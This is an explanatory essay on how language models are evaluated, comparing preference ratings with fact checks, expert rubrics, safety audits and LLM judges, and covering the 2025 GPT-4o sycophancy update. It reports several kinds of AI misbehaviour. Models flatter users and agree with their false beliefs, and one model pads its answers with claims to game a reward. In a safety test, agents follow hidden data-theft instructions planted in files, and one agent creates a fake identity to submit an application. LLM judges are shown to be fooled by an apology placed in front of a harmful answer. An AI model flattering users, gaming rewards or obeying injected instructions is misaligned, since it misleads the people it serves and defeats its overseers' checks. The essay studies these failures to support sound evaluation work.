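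### Does training for warmth make models less accurate?

People often like a warm tone, so training on their ratings may make a model warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth itself reduces accuracy. They trained five models to write warmer answers, then asked them factual questions, medical questions and questions about conspiracy theories. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard capability tests hardly changed, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

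The models in that experiment learned warmth by imitating examples, not from preference ratings. The result shows what can go wrong if ratings make a model warmer, but not how much warmer they make it. The flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 is closer to a test of that because it was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though OpenAI changed several things at once.

### Preference training can make models much safer

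Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had only imitated written demonstrations. They then trained copies of it on preference data that included pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. These are the shares of harmful requests that each version answered when it should have refused, with little randomness in its writing:

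| Version | Requests like those in training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 answers | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are collections of harmful requests that the models had not trained on, so the last two versions had learned more than which specific questions to refuse. They also refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests. Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model as reinforcement learning but helped far less, probably because it can only choose among 16 answers from the original model, which may all comply with a harmful request.

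A language model judged the answers and agreed with human experts on 98.4% of judgements about whether a model had wrongly answered a harmful request. The models are old and small. The version trained on demonstrations also never saw the safety data, so the improvement comes from preferences that contain information about harm. Preferences without that information can make safety worse, as Movva and colleagues' arena-trained reward model showed.

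The results on factual accuracy are less clear. All the methods did about equally well on questions like those in training, and direct preference optimisation was among the best on unfamiliar ones. But for ordinary requests, Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, which may favour direct preference optimisation because it tends to produce long answers. Their judge agreed with experts on only 77.6% of factuality verdicts.

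Developers can also score helpfulness and safety separately during training. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, with one reward model for each. It used the safety score if the prompt was designed to provoke unsafe answers or if the safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. With a single reward, a dangerous answer can still score well because it is detailed. Meta's rule prevents this, as long as the safety model gives the dangerous answer a low score.

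Another approach, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), used human ratings to judge which answers were more helpful but had a language model judge which were less harmful, following a list of written principles. Principles can state a concern that raters would overlook, but they can also introduce biases, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics for values such as social harmony did.

For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by checking the final answer or running the code. These rewards depend on how thorough the check is, rather than on whether a rater notices an error. In Wen and colleagues' two programming runs, which both used automatic tests, the model that had to pass all of a problem's tests became more accurate, while the one that had to pass only the two simplest learned to write wrong programs that passed simple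 tests. Most requests to chatbots, including the one about chilli, have no tests to run.

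## Which direct checks find what ratings miss?

Claim-by-claim fact checks find false statements that readers overlook, and expert rubrics can also find missing warnings. Safety audits find rare failures by trying to provoke them. Hands-on testing can reveal problems nobody thought to measure. But most checks find only what their designers look for, and many now rely on LLM judges, which also make mistakes.

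### Checking one claim at a time

A rater who gives one verdict on five paragraphs can easily miss a short error. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and measures the share that a trusted source supports. It uses such small units because many sentences are only partly true. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

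FActScore (Min et al., 2023) tested three systems on biographies of 183 people, with freelancers checking every fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of an answer, where a rater who skims is least likely to notice them.

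When two freelancers checked the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them. They only had to check each fact against a given page, which is much easier than judging a whole answer.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a language model check each fact against them. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the human scores. They used it on 6,500 answers from 13 more models.

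FActScore measures only whether the stated facts are right, so a model can raise its score by saying less, and answers that decline the request don't count. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, dealt with this by also giving credit for the number of supported claims. It extracts the claims from an answer on any subject, rewrites vague ones so they make sense on their own, drops irrelevant ones and uses a search engine to look for evidence on the rest.

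SAFE's score is called F1@K. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

*P* is precision, the supported share. *R* is recall, which reaches its maximum when the answer contains *K* supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either of them is low. With *K* set to 20, it works out like this:

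| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The five-claim answer contains no errors but gets less than half the score of the first answer, because informativeness also counts toward the score. The third answer scores higher than the five-claim answer even though half of its claims lack support.

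The score depends heavily on *K*. The first answer in the table would score 0.92 if *K* were 15 and 0.68 if it were 30. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later method that extracts only verifiable claims, sets *K* to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, so a model's score can change when other models write longer answers.

F1@K also gives every claim the same weight, so a dangerous answer can score well. Suppose answer A, the long chilli recipe, makes 40 claims and only the one about the slow cooker is false. Answer B makes four claims, all true. With *K* at 20, A scores 0.99 and B scores 0.33, which puts the poisonous recipe even further ahead than a hurried rater would. The list of unsupported claims would still include the dangerous one, so evaluators need to read that list as well as the score.

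*Beyond Precision* (2026) redefines recall by building a list of relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question and measuring how many of them the answer covers. If "boil the beans first" is on the list, answer A loses credit for leaving it out.

### How reliable are automatic claim checks?

Automatic claim checkers are better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims that the claim checker VERISCORE had already checked against web search results. When both people agreed on a claim, VERISCORE was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

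So its scores are probably too low. In one test, it found support for an average of 35% of the claims in a model's biographies. If the audit's error rates applied there, the true figure would be around 57%. This correction is rough because the two people agreed with each other on just 78% of claims.

Part of the problem is that VERISCORE treats a claim with no evidence like a false one, so the result depends on where the checker looks. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and their order changed. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, labels claims as supported, contradictory or inconclusive. This separates claims for which the checker found no evidence from those a source contradicts.

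A claim can also be true but irrelevant. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a model judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests. These drops are upper limits, because only 55% of the removed claims were actually irrelevant.

The same paper retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with five published methods for making models more factual. None produced a substantial improvement on a common set of tests, though the training runs were often shorter than the originals. One retrained model had the highest precision on biographies because it answered in about one sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average, but its F1@K was by far the lowest.

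Another method rewards the model for supported claims, including irrelevant ones, so its reward rises as it adds more of them. The researchers call this reward hacking and note that 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for every model that wrote at length, so this training had not visibly taught the model to pad its answers. Stronger training might do so, because padding can still raise the reward.

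For safety, a checker's worst mistake is to approve a false claim. *EAVer* (2026) reports this separately as the false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that the checker labels as supported. Earlier methods often repeat nearly the same search for each claim, so *EAVer* also tries to reduce searching by grouping related claims and reusing evidence.

### Factuality scores in late 2026

Developers now use collections of factual tests, because a model can be accurate in one setting and unreliable in another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe Google's collection, which has four parts. Models answer from a supplied document, from an image, from memory and with web search. These are some of the scores from December 2025, in per cent:

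| Model | Average | Document | Image | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but was less accurate than its predecessor when it had to stick to a document. For a company that wants a model to summarise contracts, the document score is more useful than the average. Claude 4.5 Opus was far behind on questions it had to answer from memory but much closer when it could use a search engine. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on both search (85.6%) and memory (78.9%), according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks.

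The image test avoids the flaw that let the dangerous recipe score 0.99. People write a list of essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers most of them and contradicts nothing. One model's answer described a mural correctly in every essential respect but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white. Answer A would fail too. This rule stops many true claims from hiding a false one, but a wrong colour counts as much as a poisonous recipe.

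Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had almost the same overall accuracy, but separate scores for coverage and contradictions show how they differ. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5 covered the essential facts less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%).

An LLM judge makes both decisions. Measured against human checkers' judgments, it caught 78% of the answers with contradictions, but only 63% of the answers it flagged had one.

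AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of saying that they don't know. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those where it says it doesn't know (arrowtsx.dev, *Bigger models are not the way*, 2026). In June 2026 the rate was 28% for GLM-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a Google model had reached 4.2% by November, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly.

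The 4.2% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 86% gets 43 of the other 50 wrong and admits ignorance on seven, while one with a rate of 4.2% gets about two wrong and admits ignorance on 48. Human raters tend to mark down "I don't know", so preference votes could easily favour the first model.

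People who rely on invented facts can face serious consequences. Voss also cites a public tracker that by June 2026 had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier.

A single rating also can't show whether a model would give the same answer if asked again. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, described in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The top-scoring model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. This standard is demanding because a model that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row.

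The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of these questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old figures as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user in Scotland who gets a clear answer based on English rules may not notice the error, and so has little reason to rate the answer down.

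### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric can give a dangerous mistake more weight than a trivial one. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts points. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

Here is an invented rubric of the same kind for the chilli question:

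| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to boil the beans before slow cooking | +10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives quantities and a full method | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Suggests toppings | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says or implies that slow cooking alone makes the beans safe | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total out of 15** | | **−5** | **10** |

This rubric clearly favours the safe recipe, which scored far lower on F1@20. It also needs fewer experts, because one food scientist can write the criterion about the toxin and apply it to any number of models, whereas in a preference vote every voter has to know about the toxin. But the rubric contains only what its author thought of. Without the two criteria about boiling, answer A would have scored five out of five.

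Separate criteria can also show changes that cancel out in a total. When OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Three OpenAI models went through each conversation five times, producing 2,100 replies. These are some of the average scores out of ten:

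| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of six criteria | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The newer models were significantly better at recognising a crisis but significantly worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Neither empathy nor the total score changed significantly.

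Averages over a whole conversation can also hide its worst moments. In one conversation where a 17-year-old talks about self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.8 for crisis recognition overall but only 3.6 on the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never dropped below 7.8. This result needs repeating because there were only five runs per model and many such comparisons. Still, the timing matters because a teenager might stop talking after a bad third reply.

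A clinical psychologist designed the rubric, but an LLM judge from the first author's company did all the scoring, and no clinician checked a sample of its scores. This weakens the title's claim about empathy. All three models also scored near the top of the scale, and a judge that gives almost everything a nine may miss differences that users feel. Keeman and Keeman say a comparison with human experts is under way.

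Hand grading avoids this problem but takes much more work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of people. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

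*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees in a second round in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark easily, but the human graders could also see, for example, that models often settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

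Epoch's grades cover one organisation's work, and another employer might rank the two models differently. They also show that convenient scores other than preference votes can differ from real quality.

### Looking for one failure at a time

Targeted audits make rare failures common enough to study. In 2022, DeepMind researchers wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. They asked participants to make the chatbot break one rule at a time, and it did so in 8% of cases. It is easier to judge whether an answer breaks a specific rule than whether it is harmful, and developers can see from a failure which behaviour to fix.

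Red teaming is a broader version of the same idea, in which people look for any way to make a model cause harm. Automated behavioural audits use language models instead of people. In Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, one model receives a short description of a situation to test. It then plays the user over several turns and can simulate any tools the tested model calls. A second model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception or flattery. Researchers can run hundreds of these conversations in the time it would take a person to hold a few.

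Well-chosen prompts can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed to find a failure. For the failure that occurs in 0.076% of ordinary conversations, an evaluator needs about 3,940 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the prompts raise the failure rate to 10%, 29 conversations are enough. But the 10% rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will meet the failure, because the auditors chose the prompts to provoke it.

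The quality of an audit also depends on how it defines failure. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by government AI safety bodies from several countries. The bodies gave two AI agents tasks in nine languages and looked for fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but included a file or web page with hidden instructions to steal data, or left out details the agent needed to act safely.

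Human reviewers judged that one agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. The best results in an earlier exercise with ordinary chatbots were about 99%. The models and tasks were different, but the gap suggests that a model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it can take actions.

The low pass rates in this test, however, reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behavior. On the tasks with missing details, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work, and agents failed to complete about 30% of harmless tasks in English. A developer needs to distinguish incompetence from safety, because an agent that fails to send a fraudulent payment today may succeed after its next upgrade.

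The agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. In English, reviewers found at least two cases with one agent and five with the other. One agent created a fake identity and used it to submit an official application, while describing the task as an exercise and advising responsible use. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real life, so audits need realistic tasks and tools.

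### Judges that fall for an apology

Audits produce more transcripts than people can read, so auditors often use an LLM judge to identify failures. In the multi-country test, two LLM judges evaluated the same tasks as the human reviewers. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from the reviewers' in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

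The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure, but some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. One judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the agent had begun the task.

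The measured pass rate depends on the direction of these errors as well as their number. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks and the judge gets 20% of verdicts wrong. The measured rate is still 40% if the errors are split evenly between false passes and false failures, but it rises to 60% if they are all false passes.

Some errors come from wording unrelated to safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 LLM judges on answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one example, a user asked for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the model wrote them. The researchers made a copy that began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then gave the same tweets. The two answers are equally unsafe, so a good judge should rate them as tied.

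Most judges chose the copy with the apology more often. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest margin, 98 percentage points, measured as the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R chose the copy without the apology more often, by 49 points.

The 98 points come from pairs that were otherwise identical. A second test, closer to normal use, compared answers from two different models and added an apology to all the answers from one of them. This raised that model's win rate by at most 15 points. An effect that size could still decide which of two similar models looks safer, especially if one of them routinely apologises.

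The order of the answers had an even larger effect in this test, up to 29 points. Evaluators can largely correct for order by showing each pair both ways and averaging the verdicts. Making an answer longer without changing its meaning had almost no effect. Invented sources often made an answer look slightly *less* safe to the judges.

Judges that agreed closely with people could still be fooled. If most safe answers in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by looking for "I'm sorry". It will then fail when a model apologises but still complies with a harmful request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that combining the verdicts of several carefully chosen judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not be fooled by apologies. Evaluators can easily test this by adding an apology to harmful answers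 and checking whether the verdicts change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

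Before the release, the company ran four kinds of checks:

- Automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of chat performance and personality, mostly gave good results.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users got the new version. OpenAI looked at their thumbs, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. They seemed to like the update.
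- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of OpenAI's required release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems. The expert testers hadn't named it either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

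OpenAI relied on good numbers despite a vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they relied partly on thumbs and preferences, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their feedback will flatter more and then do well in a test that uses that feedback. Thumbs feedback also always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person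 writes the prompt and rates the answer.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs reward caused the flattery. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The company's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account added more specific promises. OpenAI would:

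- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even if A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates early
- improve its automatic tests and A/B experiments
- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behaviour
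- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

### What a tester's impression can establish

If a tester finds a model praising someone's plan to stop taking essential medication, that single transcript proves the failure is possible, however well the model scores elsewhere. Testers can also notice problems that nobody has named yet and that therefore have no test.

But an impression can't show how often something happens, what caused it or whether a model is safe. If ten testers notice nothing wrong, that is little evidence against a failure that affects one conversation in 1,300. Testers may also use a model differently from the public. Lambert thinks people at leading companies often miss problems because they write clever prompts or use versions that show a model at its best.

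The GPT-4o update is weak evidence that companies should trust their testers over their metrics. The case is well known because the testers turned out to be right, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that caused no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such warnings are. Lambert notes that odd-seeming models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to pin down what is wrong with them. He also says the withdrawn version may have been a better assistant for most purposes, failing mainly at personal reflection and debate.

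The best response to a vague warning is to build a test from it. OpenAI could have used the testers' transcripts to list situations in which the new model seemed to agree too readily. Suppose the company had run 200 prompts based on these situations through both versions, and reviewers who didn't know which was which had found flattery in 10% of the old model's answers and 25% of the new one's. That difference would be about four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

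## How should preference data and audits be combined?

Evaluators should first set a limit on serious failures, then use preference ratings to choose among the models that stay within it. They should also publish the audit results and preference ratings separately, because a model with a popular style can get a good combined score despite a high failure rate. Checking models against the limit requires a large audit, though, and someone has to decide what counts as a failure.

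### One choice between two models

In a hypothetical case, a cooking website is choosing between two chatbot models, A and B. Visitors compare the two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site also has both models answer 1,000 randomly chosen visitor questions. A food scientist marks an answer as a failure if following it could make someone ill. The site will accept a failure rate of at most 1.5%.

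| | Share of votes | Failures in 1,000 | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58% | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Model B | 42% | 7 | 0.3% to 1.4% |

The two intervals overlap, but B probably is safer. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is about 2.2 times its standard error.

### A single weighted score

The site could combine the two results into one number, where *w* is the weight on safety:

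$$\text{score} = w \times (100 - \text{failure rate}) + (1 - w) \times \text{share of votes}$$

| Weight on safety | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.1 | 70.7 | A |
| 90% | 94.2 | 93.6 | A |
| 95% | 96.2 | 96.4 | B |

Even a site that gives safety 90% of the weight picks the model with more than twice as many dangerous answers. The models differ by 16 points on votes but only 1.1 points on safety, so B, the safer model, wins only if safety gets more than about 93.6% of the weight.

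The scale matters as much as the weights. For example, if the site gave the better model 100 and the worse one 0 on each measure, B would rank first whenever safety had more than half the weight.

People can debate whether a trade-off is reasonable much more easily when it is given in counts than as "90% safety". Per 1,000 questions, A gets 160 more votes than B and gives 11 more dangerous answers, so choosing A means accepting one more dangerous answer for about every 15 extra votes.

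A weighted score also lets popularity make up for safety failures. Suppose a version of A won 80% of the votes and B won 20%. With 95% of the weight on safety, that version could fail on 3.8% of questions and still score higher than B, by 95.4 to 95.3. It is reasonable to trade clarity against brevity this way, but a friendly tone should not make up for a risk of food poisoning.

### Separate results, side by side

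The site could instead publish the table above and leave the choice to its users. Elhassan and colleagues recommend separate reporting for medical models, with failure rates broken down by specialty and difficulty. An overall average would not show how much specialties differ. In their data, 0.5% of answers in endocrinology failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 38.2% in pathology.

Reporting results separately lets a hospital kitchen and a site for experienced cooks make different choices from the same evidence. But it doesn't settle which model to choose, and people who have already seen the numbers can usually find a reason to favour the one they wanted. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had good user ratings but uneasy testers, and it had no rule for what to do when the two conflicted.

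### A limit that comes first

With a threshold, the site first removes any model that breaks the 1.5% limit, then compares the rest by their votes. The result depends on whether a model must be shown to meet the limit to stay in, or shown to break it to be removed.

If the site accepts a model only when the audit shows it is safe enough, the upper end of the model's interval must be below 1.5%. The upper end is 1.4% for B and 2.8% for A, so only B passes, and the site chooses it even though visitors prefer A. If the site instead rejects a model only when the audit shows it is too dangerous, it rejects those whose lower end is above 1.5%. A's lower end is 1.1%, so both models pass, and the site chooses A because visitors prefer it.

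| Design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted score, 90% on safety | A |
| Weighted score, 95% on safety | B |
| Separate results | Left to the reader |
| Limit, and the model must show it is below 1.5% | B |
| Limit, and the audit must show it is above 1.5% | A |

For failures that can seriously hurt people, a model should pass only if the entire confidence interval for its failure rate is below the limit. If only part of the interval had to be below the limit, a developer could pass by running a tiny audit, since a small sample gives a wide interval that almost always reaches below the limit.

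This stricter rule rejects some good models. B passed narrowly, and one more failure would have pushed the upper end of its interval to about 1.6%, above the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.7%, less than half the limit, would fail at least eight of 1,000 questions about 40% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the chance of wrongly rejecting it falls to about 8%.

A single limit also allows errors that could cause botulism as often as errors that could cause a mild stomach ache, so evaluators need stricter limits for worse harms. Enforcing stricter limits requires larger audits. Even if an audit finds no failures in 1,000 answers, evaluators can conclude only that the model's failure rate is probably below about 0.3%.

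### Random samples and targeted ones

The site can apply its limit to the 1,000 questions because it picked them at random. A targeted audit is instead meant to discover what kinds of failure exist.

Suppose 2% of visitors' questions involve a known hazard such as raw beans or home canning. The site tests 1,000 other questions and finds 5 failures (0.5%). It then tests 200 hazardous ones and finds 40 failures (20%). Pooling them gives 45 failures in 1,200, or 3.75%, which greatly overstates what visitors will meet. To estimate the real rate, the site has to weight each group by its share of ordinary questions:

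$$0.98 \times 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 20\% = 0.89\%$$

The extra hazardous questions are still worth asking because a random sample of 1,200 questions would contain only about 24 hazardous ones, too few to measure a failure rate well.

Reweighting works only if the 200 questions are a random sample of the hazardous questions that visitors ask. If testers wrote them to trick the model, nobody knows how often visitors ask similar questions, so the correct weight is unknown. In that case, the site should report the failures as a list and search its ordinary questions for similar cases.

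The same caution applies to mixing text and image questions, which Elhassan and colleagues advise analysing separately.

### Disagreements show experts where to look

Experts can't read every answer, but comparing ratings with rubric scores can help them choose which ones to review. If voters preferred an answer that scored badly on the rubric, the answer may be persuasive and wrong, or the rubric may penalise something harmless. If voters rejected an answer that scored well, the rubric may have left out something people need.

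Suppose the site has 10,000 pairs of answers with both a vote and rubric scores. In 600 of them, voters chose the answer with the lower rubric score. Experts read 200 of those pairs and find a serious error in the winning answer in 60 (30%). They also read 200 random pairs from the other 9,400 and find such an error in two (1%). Across all 10,000 pairs, that suggests

$$600 \times 30\% + 9{,}400 \times 1\% = 180 + 94 = 274$$

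winning answers with serious errors.

About a third of the errors are in pairs where the vote and the rubric agreed. That estimate is rough because it depends on two answers, but it shows why experts shouldn't read only the pairs where the two disagreed. If neither the voters nor the rubric's author knew about the toxin in kidney beans, the dangerous chilli recipe would win the vote and get a high score.

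Disagreement among the experts is useful too. Elhassan and colleagues suggest that it can point to missing details in a question, a hazard only some experts spotted, or a criterion that experts from different specialties interpret differently. In their data, clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness.

### Flipping votes to favour safety

Elhassan and colleagues propose another way to combine the two kinds of evidence. They flip a clinician's vote if the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley-Terry model to get a "safety-adjusted" ranking.

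The researchers report that this moved several more cautious models up and some persuasive but weaker ones down. They chart the new order without giving the adjusted scores, so readers can't tell how much the scores changed. Small changes could be enough to reorder the models. The two most preferred models would split their votes about 52 to 48, so a net flip of just over 2% of the votes between them would swap their places.

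The rule would reverse the vote in at most about 315 of the 5,168 comparisons with complete scores, because clinicians rarely voted against their own scores.

It also ignores the size of the difference in accuracy scores, so an excellent answer can lose its vote to one that scored a single point higher. It ignores the clinician's other reasons for the vote, such as completeness. And it assumes that the scores are right and the vote is wrong, although the same person gave both and could have made a mistake in either.

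The rule can even favour the more harmful answer. Suppose a clinician gives these scores:

| | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Answer 2 | −1 | +2 |

When one answer is more accurate and the other is safer, the rule reverses the clinician's choice, whichever it is. For example, if answer 1 is safer and answer 2 is more accurate but could mislead a patient, the rule flips a vote for answer 1 because of accuracy and a vote for answer 2 because of safety.

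Flipping also doesn't help when both answers in a pair are equally dangerous, because one still wins and its model's score still rises. A better rule would be to stop any answer scoring −1 or lower from winning, record no winner if both answers fail, and publish each model's failure rate next to the ranking. Elhassan and colleagues call their ranking context-dependent because different models answered different cases.

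### How developers decide on a release

Until the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It has since promised that rough measurements or testers' impressions of such problems will be enough to block a release, even if users like the model.

This is a threshold design, and it correctly puts user approval second. But OpenAI's commitment includes no figure for how much deception or sycophancy is too much, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI should have stopped a particular model.

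Anthropic rewrote two of its risk thresholds in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its report, Anthropic put its models below the new threshold but accepted that they might significantly help such people. The new wording may be better, but a limit protects the public less if the developer that set it can rewrite it when a model gets close.

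Developers publish many of their results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that its cards include outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the selection to OpenAI. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists tests of GPT-5.6, dated July 2026, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. These risks are serious, but tests for them provide little evidence of how often a chatbot gives bad medical or cooking advice.

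### Assessors inside the companies

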